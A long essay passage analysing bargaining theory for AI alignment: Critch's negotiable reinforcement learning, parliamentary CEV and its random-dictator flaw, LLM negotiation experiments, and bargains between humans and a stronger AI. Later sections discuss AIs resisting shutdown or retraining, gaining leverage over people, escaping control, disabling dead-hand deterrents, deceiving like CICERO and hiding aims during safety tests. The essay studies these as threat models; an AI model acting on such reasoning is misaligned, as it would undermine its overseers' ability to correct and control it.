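An early proposal, now mainly of historical interest, is *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017). Critch considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple with a household robot, who might build one machine to act for both. His method takes each party's utilities and beliefs about how the world works, along with a pair of starting weights, and produces a policy, which is a rule for what the machine should do after anything it might observe. Critch requires this policy to be Pareto efficient, judging each party's prospects by that party's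 own beliefs.

He proves that when the parties' beliefs differ, the machine can't in general keep the weights fixed. After each observation, it has to give more priority to whoever predicted that observation better. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 80%, Ben puts it at 40%, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, the machine multiplies Ann's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.4, so she counts twice as much as he does. If it stays dry, he counts three times as much as she does.

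Suppose the machine then divides 100 units between them, and each values their share at its square root. Ann gets 80 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Both prefer this to a guaranteed 50 because, as in a bet, each expects to profit from the other's mistake.

Accurate beliefs therefore become a source of bargaining power. If Ann's forecasts stay twice as good as Ben's, after ten observations the machine gives her interests about a thousand times as much weight as his. Ben agreed to this only because he overrated his own forecasts. A country with better scientists or spies could gradually gain control of a shared machine in the same way. Critch doesn't say what the starting weights should be. Different weights can lead to different efficient policies, so the parties have to bargain over which policy to adopt.

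Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, wanted to include everyone. His *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests a goal for a very advanced AI that its makers are extremely confident they can align. Roughly, the AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and understood and controlled themselves better. It would do this only to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

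People might still disagree after this extrapolation. In the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), each person has a delegate who knows that person's extrapolated preferences, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. The result is a single plan for everybody.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had first suggested such a parliament for a single person unsure which moral theory is true. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt later modelled that person's problem with the weighted version of Nash's rule. Their model treats the rival theories as bargaining parties, weights each by the person's confidence in it, and selects the option they would agree on.

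Suppose someone is 99% confident in a theory that mildly favours an act, and 1% confident in a theory that condemns it a thousand times as strongly. If she adds up the verdicts, weighted by her confidence, the theory she hardly believes will determine the result. Nash's rule prevents this, because multiplying one theory's numbers by a thousand doesn't change which agreement the rule selects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt nevertheless preferred the sum. According to Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, one of the pair's objections was that Nash's rule is too conservative.

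The most recent of the four proposals addresses the cost of all this computation. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, think an AI should work out the ideal agreement only when the decision justifies the effort, and otherwise use a cheaper method that usually gives a similar answer. It could consult the people affected, simulate a negotiation between them, ask what would happen if everyone acted in the same way, or follow a rule that earlier bargains produced. It should choose the method m that maximises the expected value of

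(Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ) − C,

where each Δu is one person's gain over a "non-cooperative baseline" under the arrangement that the method leads to, and C is the cost of using the method. The inputs are estimates of these gains and costs, and the output is an action.

In this formula, doubling one person's utility numbers doubles the product but leaves the cost unchanged, so an arbitrary choice of units can determine whether a simulated negotiation is worth the effort.

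Despite its name, resource-rational contractualism is closer to the mutual-advantage tradition than to Scanlon. Its parties are self-interested, and each joins because they do better than they would with their best outside option. But Levine and colleagues exclude coercion, manipulation and deception, and they accept that Scanlon's test could replace the Nash product.

### Where power gets in

The four schemes differ in whom they include and where the bargaining starts.

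| Scheme | Parties | Baseline | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiable reinforcement learning | Those who might build or buy the machine | Separate, competing machines | Negotiated, then moved towards the better predictor |
| Parliamentary CEV | All existing humans, after extrapolation | One person, drawn by lot, decides everything | Equal |
| Resource-rational contractualism | Everyone the decision affects | No cooperation | Equal |
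| Nash's rule for moral theories | Theories that one person finds plausible | Several candidates | That person's confidence in each |

Anyone the designers leave out gets only what the included parties want to give. CEV includes only existing humans, so animals and future people would depend on the concern of people alive now, as Rosko the dog depended on Bob.

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose a richer and a poorer group will share 100 units if they agree. The designers could assume that the status quo will continue without an agreement, with 60 units for the richer group and 10 for the poorer one. Or they could assume a catastrophe that leaves both groups with nothing, perhaps because the groups race to build rival AIs and lose control of them. Or they could use a random-dictator baseline, in which a fair coin toss decides which group takes everything, so each group would get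 50 units on average.

| Baseline | Fallbacks in units | Both groups value units linearly | Poorer group is more cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | (60, 10) | 75/25 | 76/24 |
| Shared catastrophe | (0, 0) | 50/50 | 67/33 |
| Random dictator | (50, 50) | 50/50 | 63/37 |

The middle column of results applies Nash's rule with equal weights. Replacing the status quo baseline with either of the others transfers 25 units to the poorer group, even though the groups and the available agreements stay the same. The first two baselines are predictions, and people could in principle argue about which is more accurate. The random-dictator baseline is not a prediction, since nobody expects a coin toss to settle humanity's future. It is appealing because it gives both sides the same chance, which is an impartial reason for choosing it.

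In the last column, the poorer group values units by their square root. The random-dictator baseline protects it only partly, because a coin toss for all the units is worth no more to it than a guaranteed 25. So even a baseline that treats the groups equally lets the group more willing to take risks do better. A designer could prevent this by assigning everyone the same attitude to risk, but the system would then no longer compute what these people would agree to.

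So far each group has counted as one party. If each person counts equally instead, and the poorer group has three million members and the richer group one million, the catastrophe baseline gives 25/75, the same amount per head. The designers could also keep groups as the parties but split the poorer group in two, perhaps because its members speak two languages. Under the status quo baseline, three parties then share the surplus of 30, and the division changes from 75/25 to 70/30. Counting individuals avoids arguments about where one group ends and another begins.

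If the system has to ask people what they want, they also have a reason to lie about how much they would mind a breakdown. Suppose the poorer group convinces the system that a catastrophe would be no worse for it than getting 60 units. Its fallback under the catastrophe baseline then rises from 0 to 60, and it gets 80 of the 100. If the system believes this lie from both groups, no division gives each of them 60, so it has nothing to recommend. An AI that could read people's preferences directly would remove the incentive to lie, though many people might object to being read more than to an unequal share.

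### The flaw in the random-dictator baseline

Thomas Cederborg noticed that the random-dictator baseline goes badly wrong when some people want to hurt others, though it looks attractive when there are only two groups who each want more for themselves. He presents the problem as a thought experiment about parliamentary CEV in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*.

Here is a simple version with ten people. Nine of them want everyone to have an ordinary good life, which each rates at +1, where zero is a life with nothing good or bad in it. The tenth, Dan, wants the other nine to suffer, which they would each rate at −100. With a random dictator, each of the nine has a 90% chance of an ordinary life and a 10% chance of whatever Dan wants:

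0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1.

So an agreement that left the nine at −9 would count as a gain for all of them, even though −9 is far worse than a life with nothing in it.

Dan's fallback is a 10% chance of getting his ideal outcome. Suppose he cares about nothing else, so ordinary lives for everyone are worth 0 to him and his ideal is worth 1. He will then refuse to leave the other nine alone, because that is worth 0 to him and his fallback is worth 0.1. Suppose also that the nine would rate a milder form of cruelty at −5 and Dan would rate it at 0.3, and that the parties can agree to lotteries between outcomes. Every agreement Dan would accept leaves the others at −1 or lower. Nash's rule, counting each person equally, leaves them at about −1.8.

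| Baseline | Fallback of each of the nine | Dan's fallback | Result for each of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lives for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Random dictator | −9.1 | 0.1 | −1.8 |

Dan gets this result without threatening anyone, and he has no credibility problem because he wants to hurt people. His bargaining position would be even stronger if he wanted something worse. If his ideal left the others at −1,000, their fallback would be −99.1.

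The CEV page now has a note accepting the criticism. A comment on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* quotes the note as saying that the baseline gives an "outsized and potentially fatal amount of power" to people with preferences like Dan's.

The problem is less severe if people like Dan are rare. If only one person in a million were like him, the others' fallback would drop below zero only if he wanted something about a million times as bad as an ordinary life is good. Nobody today could do that to everyone else, but a superintelligence might keep people alive and in pain for a very long time. Extrapolation might change Dan's mind, but the designers would have to be confident that it would change the minds of nearly everyone like him. Bostrom's original parliament faced less of this danger, because moral theories rarely aim to make things as bad as possible by one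 another's standards.

### Repairing the baseline

One repair would limit the delegates to plans that leave nobody worse off than if no one had built the AI. Dan could not then get anyone hurt, but he, like everyone else, could veto any plan that made him worse off. Suppose Dan thinks the others are heretics, and prefers a world without AI to one run by an AI that refuses to punish them. He would veto any plan that spares them, and they would veto any plan that punishes them, so no plan is left and the AI does nothing.

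This could easily happen in a large population. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding such a view, the chance that nobody held it would be about 0.03%. Using a world in which the AI exists but never acts as the baseline would not solve the problem, since some people might object only to an AI that acts. When economists call a policy a Pareto improvement, they usually ignore anyone who would hate to see heretics prosper. They can do this because such people don't have a veto over economic policy.

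Cederborg suggests giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to her. The nine could then block Dan's wish to see them suffer. This resembles Gauthier's proviso, which also removed some advantages before the bargaining began. The main difficulty with Cederborg's suggestion is deciding which preferences refer to whom. A father's wish that his daughter marry refers to her, but a developer's wish to flood a valley may refer to nobody, even if people live there. If the rule instead covers everyone a preference would affect, nearly everyone gets a say over nearly everything, and the system again has to decide whose influence should prevail.

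Sen showed in 1970 that personal rights of this kind can also conflict with efficiency. Two people who care strongly about each other's private choices may both prefer an outcome in which neither makes his own choice. It may be reasonable to give up some efficiency to keep Dan away from the other nine, but the system then no longer carries out every agreement that people would make.

The system could also bargain twice. The first round would treat each person as already satisfied with how everyone else's life is going, so Dan's wish to hurt people would have no effect. In this example, that would give all nine an ordinary life. The second round would use people's real preferences, with the first result as the baseline. Dan could no longer get anyone hurt, but people who cared about one another could still agree to help. The method would be harder to apply if Dan wanted to create new people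 and mistreat them, because those people would not be included in either round.

Changing the bargaining rule is less reliable. In the reversed example, where nine people like Dan want to hurt one victim and bargaining starts from the shared catastrophe, Nash's rule leaves the victim with only 0.1 because it multiplies together the gains of all nine. Gauthier's rule leaves her with 0.5 because it depends only on the largest proportional concession. But with one Dan and nine potential victims, and a random dictator as the starting point, Gauthier's rule gives each of the nine about −3.9, less than Nash's rule does.

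It seems better, then, to decide which preferences may count against other people before choosing a formula. Scanlon would say that Dan's enjoyment of suffering gives the nine no reason to accept it. A bargaining rule can't make this judgement because, as Roemer objected, it uses only information about utilities. The designers have to make that judgement themselves, although part of the appeal of bargaining was that they wouldn't have to decide whose values were better.

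### What people choose as a compromise

Whether people would want a machine to settle their disagreements with Nash's rule is partly an empirical question. Moore and colleagues asked adults in the United States to advise an imaginary local health department. Each participant saw what three proposals would do for three groups of equal size, and chose the best compromise. In one scenario, the proposals reduced the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts, in dollars:

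| Proposal | Group apple | Group bee | Group cow | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A utilitarian who adds up the savings would choose proposal two, but the Nash product is highest for proposal three. In the main set of scenarios, where every benefit was 1, 51 or 101, the two rules gave different results in only 162 of 19,657 cases. The researchers sampled 18 of these and presented each in four contexts, such as waiting times and years of life.

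They also showed participants different charts. One chart showed the proposals as areas, which correspond to the sum, and another showed them as volumes, which correspond to the product. For each version of the survey, they collected 216 responses to scenarios in which the rules disagreed.

| Charts shown | Chose the Nash product's proposal | Chose the utilitarian sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
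| Volumes | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would have given each rule about a third of the responses. The preference for the Nash product was strongest with the area chart, a format that should have favored the sum if it favored either rule. When both rules selected the same proposal, participants who saw only numbers chose it in just 56 of 132 responses, so they seem to have found the task hard. The sample was also unusual, since only 646 of the 3,239 people who took the qualifying test answered every question correctly.

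The results are good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence that people think about compromise as bargaining. The Nash product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than most versions of a sum with a penalty for inequality. But at two moderate settings of the penalty, the sum matched the Nash product in all the main scenarios, so we can't tell from those responses whether participants wanted a bargain or just less inequality.

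The experiment didn't vary bargaining power either, since all the groups had the same size and fallback. Suppose that groups bee and cow could each save $50 without an agreement, while group apple could save nothing. Measured from these fallbacks, proposal three scores 51 × 1 × 1 = 51, and proposal two scores 1 × 51 × 51 = 2,601. Nash's rule now selects proposal two, which leaves group apple with $1. People who chose proposal three because it treated the groups equally might well reject the rule here. An experiment that changed the fallbacks but kept the same proposals would help show whether people accept bargaining power or only the equal results that Nash's rule gives when power is equal.

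Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to several language models. GPT-4, then one of the most capable, also preferred the Nash product when the rules disagreed. But when the rules agreed, it did no better than chance in most versions of the main test, although it could do the arithmetic when asked. In practice, the choice of rule may not always matter much. The researchers examined two existing collections of moral judgements and found that the two rules disagreed in about 1% of cases. They also cite an earlier project that trained a language model to write statements a group could agree on, where three rules for combining preferences gave similar results.

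In the 2026 revision of their paper, Levine and colleagues test whether language models can simulate a bargain when prompted to. They developed the prompts on 130 stories in which a stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his absent neighbour's property. In one hard case, Hank would get $1 million for replacing one of the neighbour's flowers with a plastic one, and in an easy case he would get ten cents for pouring concrete down the neighbour's drains.

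The main test used 240 stories about AI agents, half of them easy and half hard. In the hard cases, the agent could benefit everyone by breaking a rule. For instance, it could open an absent colleague's private email archive to save a project that the colleague's job depended on. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would do more harm and benefit only whoever broke it. Levine and colleagues counted breaking the rule as correct in every hard case and following it as correct in every easy one.

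They tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, all models from 2025, with four prompts:

- A minimal prompt asked only for a yes or no. It used little computation and was reasonably accurate, though less so on hard cases.
- A rule-based prompt told the model to apply simple moral rules. It also used little computation, but was often wrong on hard cases.
- A bargaining prompt told the model to simulate a negotiation. It was almost always right but used the most computation.
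- A resource-rational prompt told the model to choose between rules and bargaining. It was usually right and used less computation than bargaining every time.

The near-perfect score for simulated bargaining doesn't show that the models' answers are right, because the researchers chose which answers counted as correct by asking what would benefit everyone, and the bargaining prompt told the models to look for that. Someone who cares about privacy, for example, might think the agent should leave the archive alone. The test does show that the models can follow the method and that the method uses more computation.

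These stories don't vary bargaining power, and their yes-or-no format leaves out how the gains are divided, which power usually affects. Suppose that Hank needs his neighbour's permission to replace the flower, that the flower itself is worth nothing, and that both men value money linearly. Nash's rule would give them $500,000 each. The models only had to answer whether Hank may replace the flower, so their answers don't show whether they would give the neighbour half the money or a token $100. The person being simulated is also absent and can't correct the simulation, so whoever runs it gains some power over her. For example, an AI that works for Hank might be too quick to conclude that the neighbour would agree.

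### Would the strong take part?

Critch gives a practical reason for letting the terms reflect bargaining power. Two countries that could each build a powerful AI will share one only if both prefer that to building their own. If either finds the terms unattractive, they may race to build separate systems instead, which would leave less time to make them safe.

In the case of the richer and poorer groups, the richer group has 60 units under the status quo, so it would refuse an equal split. But, like the compliance argument, this shows only that the richer group must get more than its fallback, and a 61/39 split would meet that condition just as well as a 75/25 split.

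The argument also depends on how well the strong would do alone. Critch wants parties to cooperate partly because racing is dangerous. If failing to agree carried a 30% chance of a catastrophe that left both groups with nothing, their fallbacks would drop from 60 and 10 to 42 and 7. Nash's rule would then give the richer group 67.5, but even an equal split would leave it better off than no deal. Any risk above one in six would make an equal split acceptable to it. A strong party can therefore reasonably demand less for staying out of a race when the race is more dangerous. But a reckless party that underestimates the danger can still hold out for more than 60, which gives strong parties a reason to appear reckless.

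The need to get the strong to take part is no reason to include most people, who could neither build a powerful AI nor stop someone else from building one. A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubts that developers would include them anyway, since developers would rather align an AI with their own goals than with everyone's. One reply is that building a limited AI that follows instructions would not rule out later building one that serves a whole group. Yudkowsky's plan for CEV assumes a limited AI as a first step.

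An impartial theorist can agree that the strong need a reason to take part without thinking that this makes their terms just. Giving the richer group 61 units may be worth it to avoid a race, just as paying a ransom may be worth it to free a hostage. She would want the designers to treat the extra 11 units as a concession and keep it as small as possible.

She could add that equal weights may be easier to agree on. Hundreds of governments and companies could argue for years about their relative strength, while "everyone counts equally" is a simple proposal they can all recognise. Schelling makes the same point about equal splits. Both arguments are limited, because if one party is much stronger than the rest and everyone knows it, its strength may be just as easy to recognise.

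The case for letting an agreement reflect bargaining power is weakest when the agreement is permanent. Buchanan's parties could renegotiate when the balance of power shifted, but an AI that carried out one agreement forever would keep rewarding today's strong parties after they had lost the power that earned them their terms. Strong parties need an incentive to join, and to stay for as long as they could leave. They no longer need one once the AI is powerful enough to stop anyone from leaving.

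## A bargain with a much stronger AI

So far AI has appeared only as a machine that works out other parties' agreements. Suppose instead that an AI is one of the parties and has its own aims. It might want computing power for a project that no human cares about, while people want medicines that it could design. Bargaining theory requires only that each party prefer some outcomes to others, so it applies whether or not the AI can feel anything.

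Let humanity be one party and the AI the other, with 100 units to divide that both value linearly. Nash's rule gives these results:

| AI's fallback | Human fallback | AI's share | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | No deal | No deal |
| 0 | −80 | 90 | 10 |

In the first four rows, people lose half a unit for every unit the AI could get without them, even if it never threatens anyone. When its fallback reaches 100, there is nothing to agree on, because any unit it gave up would leave it worse off.

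In the last row, the AI would get nothing on its own, but it can push people to −80 without losing anything itself. Each side then gains 90 from a deal, so the AI ends up with 90 and people with 10. If the AI could push people to −100, it would take all 100 units, and people would still be much better off than if they had refused. The two advantages add up, so an AI that could get 60 on its own and push people to −40 would also take all 100.

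*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) presents a system that proposes divisions for negotiating parties. It is meant to give nobody less than their fallback and to come as close as possible to Nash's solution, and the paper describes such divisions as equitable. Even a perfect version of this system would give people 5 units if the AI could get 90 alone.

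Gauthier's proviso would rule out the threat in the last row, along with any part of the AI's fallback that it would seize from people. Taken literally, the proviso would go further and set each party's fallback at what it would have had if the other had never existed. Without people there would be no AI, so the AI's fallback would be zero, however much it could now do alone. If people would have had 30 of the 100 units without the AI, they would get 65. But children would not exist without their parents either, and few people think this entitles parents to treat everything their children later earn as a gift. Gauthier also admitted that his case for the proviso is weaker when one party has far better technology.

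### What else changes

Hobbes could argue for equal terms because even the weakest person could kill the strongest. This would not be true of an AI running in many data centres, since destroying one copy would leave the others. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) sorts AI systems by their power relative to humanity. People can reliably control a low-power system, however much its aims conflict with theirs. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on the wide range between the two, where an AI might win a fight but would take a real risk by starting one.

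As an AI improves, it also has less use for people, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 units of research or repair ten servers, while a person can do one unit of research or repair one server. The AI is better at both, but each repair takes time in which it could have done 100 units of research, so it gains by giving a person anything less than that in exchange for the repair. Economists call this comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein use it to argue that trade with people could remain worthwhile long after AIs had surpassed them at every task.

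Their argument holds only if the AI's time is scarce and people keep the resources they live on. If the land and electricity that support one worker could instead run a machine that repaired five servers an hour, the AI might gain more by taking those resources than by hiring the worker. A human employer might also gain from evicting people, but the law usually prevents it.

A very capable AI might also be harder to catch cheating. That would weaken Gauthier's case for keeping agreements, which depended on people recognising cheats often enough. Salib and Goldstein mention CICERO, a 2022 program that plays the strategy game Diplomacy better than the average human, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later breaks. People have the advantage of being able to test an AI in thousands of staged situations before dealing with it, but Salib and Goldstein cite research in which models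 hid their aims during safety tests.

Finally, terms that both sides accept today may not last. Buchanan expected people to renegotiate when the balance of power shifted, and here everyone can see the shift coming. Suppose people could shut the AI down now and live on 40 units a year without it. Cooperation would produce 100 units a year, and Nash's rule would give people 70 of them this year. Next year the AI will be able to get 90 units alone, people will have no fallback, and their share will drop to 5. Over two years, people would get 75 units by cooperating and 80 by shutting the AI down, so they shut it down, even though cooperation would have produced 200 units in total.

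The AI would promise people 20 units in the second year to prevent this, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein call this problem a Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian's claim that Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power made war inevitable.

At present, AI companies hold most of the power. They own their systems and may legally retrain, restrict, copy or delete them as they please. They can use a system's work without its agreement, as the stronger creatures in Hume's example could with the weaker ones. Because a company would get nearly everything its AI produces even without a bargain, mutual advantage offers the AI almost nothing, even if it can suffer. The AI gets better terms only once it can withhold its work, escape or fight back. An AI that understood this would have a reason to become dangerous. If it later became the stronger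 party, it could also use the same theory to defend treating people this way.

### When language models haggle

Researchers have started to measure what happens when stronger and weaker language models negotiate. In one of the most realistic tests, *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 employees. Each employee had $100 to spend and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel for a week, without consulting anyone.

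The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants exchanged real goods based on one of the all-Opus versions, in which the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, the stronger model, Opus, got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same person's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

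The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 favouring neither side. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with their colleagues, so the gaps might be larger, or easier to notice, when more is at stake. But if people can't tell that they got worse terms, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the terms were fair.

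*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar advantage in simulated shopping, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, was always the buyer, the price reduction differed by up to 14.9% depending on which model was selling. Larger models in the Qwen family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. GPT-3.5 and a small Qwen model reached agreement more often than average, but on less profitable terms.

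In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models that each had private information bargained over supply contracts. The most capable models made deals that created 98.9% of the possible value, compared with 96.4% for mid-tier models and 91.0% for the weakest. How the parties divided that value depended more on which company had made the model and on how patient the parties were. This fits Rubinstein's point that a party can do badly just because it is less patient than the other.

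General ability doesn't guarantee skill at bargaining either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that models can usually say what the other side wants but don't reliably use this knowledge when they trade concessions over several turns. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tests nine language models against other kinds of negotiating programs. Against the two strongest programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none.

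These experiments all measure bargaining skill, not the ability to coerce. None of the models could steal the bicycle or hurt its owner, and the worst outcome for a seller with a weak model was failing to sell. This skill works like a larger weight in Nash's rule. Unlike a credible threat, it can't leave people with less than they would have had on their own.

This limit assumes that nobody accepts a deal worse than their fallback. In the supply-contract experiment, some models agreed to terms they expected to lose money on, and these deals accounted for 12.2% of the lost value. An AI that could talk people into such deals wouldn't need to threaten them.

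### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein want to use the law to make peace more attractive than conflict. They start with a game in which people and AIs can either attack each other or leave each other alone. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are as follows, with the human payoff first:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
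| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, so the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein think current law makes such a conflict likely, because a company has strong reason to replace an AI that shares only some of its aims, and the AI then has a reason to resist.

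A right not to be shut down could help only if people gained enough from exploiting AIs to leave both sides better off. Suppose people kept exploiting AIs but guaranteed them 1,500 of the 5,000 units. AIs would prefer this to fighting for 1,000, and people would prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. But if exploiting AIs yielded only 3,999, people could not give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people would honour such a right, because everything it gave AIs would come out of people's own share.

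In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A court couldn't enforce a contract not to go to war, since the loser might not survive to sue. But it could enforce an agreement to exchange a vaccine for some computing time. In their model each trade gives each side 3 units, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so peace depends on each side expecting the other to cooperate. They think legal rights would help by signalling that people intend to trade.

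In the model, people and AIs trade on equal terms by assumption. Each trade produces 6 units, and either side would accept anything above the 1 unit it has without trading. Suppose a stronger AI took 4.5 units from each trade and left people with 1.5. The AI's total would pass 5,000 units after 1,112 trades, while people would need 3,334. Worse terms for people would therefore give the AI more reason to keep the peace and people less. So even if Salib and Goldstein are right that trade can prevent war, an AI could have strong reasons to trade but no reason to trade fairly.

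They also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that cooperation needs more trades to beat attacking. This is true only if the parties discount the future very little. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000 units, which is less than the payoff from attacking. With billions of trades a year, the discount per trade might be small enough not to matter, but the payoff from attacking may also grow as the AI gets stronger.

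Salib and Goldstein accept that neither the losses from war nor the gains from trade would restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it could ignore both. To slow AIs' progress towards that point, they would not give them rights to improve themselves, reproduce or have comprehensive privacy. AIs could also lose their other rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous to people. These limits would help only while people were strong enough to enforce them.

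*Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up the proposal and suggests giving AIs the autonomy they ask for, and eventually many of the rights of human adults. It contrasts this approach with the AI control research of Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, which tries to stop AIs with the wrong aims from escaping or subverting safety measures. Control keeps the AI's bargaining fallback low, whereas granting freedom raises it in the hope that trade will increase the total enough to make up for people's smaller share.

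### How much would an AI pay for peace?

Matthew Barnett, who works at the AI startup Mechanize, expects people and AIs with different aims to reach a negotiated settlement more often than they fight. War is wasteful, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Rational parties generally go to war only if they misjudge each other's strength, can't commit to a deal or are fighting over something they can't divide. Barnett doesn't think these conditions are likely to apply between people and AIs. Still, he has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5%, if AI transforms the economy this century.

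Even if he is right about peace, people might get very little from it. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side therefore expects to get 40% by fighting, which leaves 20% to bargain over. The table extends their example to stronger AIs, using Nash's rule to divide what the war would have destroyed.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's fallback | Human fallback | Human share |
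|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 90% | 20% | 72 | 8 | 18 |
| 100% | 20% | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| 100% | 1% | 99 | 0 | 0.5 |

An AI that was sure to win with few losses would give up almost nothing for peace. Barnett has suggested that people might still do well with as little as 0.01% of all resources. This is plausible if the AI has already spread through space, but the settlement would probably come earlier, while most of the available resources were on Earth. Eight billion people living as densely as people in Bangladesh would need about 4% of the Earth's land, not counting farmland, which now takes up about a third.

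Commitment seems to me the weakest part of Barnett's case. If an AI keeps getting stronger, it has less to lose each year by breaking the settlement. Humans might also misjudge an AI's strength, because the AI might be unable to prove it without doing serious harm or revealing something it would rather hide. Barnett also treats humanity as a single rational party, but governments have often fought wars that their people had no good reason to want.

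People could try to increase what the AI would lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy things the AI valued if the AI took over. If the AI were certain to win but half of all resources would be lost, the human share under Nash's rule would rise to 25. Automation would make the threat credible in the same way as Schelling's broken reverse gear. But the system could also go off by accident, and an AI capable of taking over might be able to disable it first.

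### Decency towards unlike agents

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith warns against expecting AIs to become cooperative liberals just because they are intelligent enough to see the benefits of cooperation. A powerful AI might need people no more than Big needed Little when Big burned him. Carlsmith describes a nightmare of Yudkowsky's in which only hard power or ethics can make an agent respect others' boundaries, and the AIs have no ethics and hold all the power.

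He nevertheless thinks that people should be decent to agents whose values differ from theirs. He imagines a sect whose members are kind and law-abiding but spend all their spare money making paperclips. Others may find this pointless, but a liberal society would have no right to stop them. Carlsmith therefore separates the worry that AIs will kill people or steal from them, which would justify an unusually forceful defence, from the worry that they will use resources in ways that people find worthless. If an AI kept within the law and used only what it owned, it is less clear that liberal principles would give people grounds to interfere.

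Carlsmith argues that people should not become the kind of threat they fear from AIs. He thinks they should give some weight to what other agents want for its own sake, help them when doing so requires little sacrifice, and not kill or enslave them. He doesn't extend this to adopting actively evil aims. He also isn't predicting that misaligned AIs will behave like the paperclip sect.

Carlsmith's reasons apply to weak AIs as well as strong ones, whereas Salib and Goldstein's case for rights applies only once an AI is strong enough to be worth making peace with. For an AI of intermediate strength, both might support letting it own property. But treating an AI decently can weaken people's bargaining position if it makes the AI more independent. In the 100-unit example, giving the AI enough property to raise its fallback from 0 to 60 would eventually reduce people's share by 30 units. Carlsmith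 could say that people should accept some loss of bargaining power to avoid keeping another agent helpless, though he would presumably want to know what the AI planned to do with the property.

### Equal standing and the problem of copies

Impartial contractualists hold that an AI that could get 90 units alone has no better claim than one that could get nothing. If the AI has the same moral standing as a person, the two start from a 50–50 split. If it has no claims of its own, people are entitled to all 100 units and would give it some only out of prudence, for instance to avoid a fight.

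We can't use Scanlon's test to decide which of these is right, just as we couldn't use it to explain why a hen should have a trustee and an oak should not. As Salib and Goldstein point out, philosophers disagree about whether a being must be conscious, or also able to feel pleasure and pain, before it matters morally. Scientists also disagree about what makes anything conscious. Salib and Goldstein avoid these questions by considering only how AIs behave. An impartial theorist can't avoid them, because if she answers them wrongly she might deny half of everything to someone entitled to it, or give it to a machine that has no welfare.

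Suppose we decide the AI does have equal standing. One AI and one person would then get 50 units each. But Salib and Goldstein, citing Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's work on digital minds, warn that AIs could copy themselves as easily as we copy and paste a file, and might soon vastly outnumber people. If the AI made eight copies of itself and each counted separately, the nine AIs and the person would get 10 units each. That is a 90/10 split, even though no one has threatened the person and everyone has been treated equally. With 72 billion copies, the eight billion people alive today would also be left with 10%.

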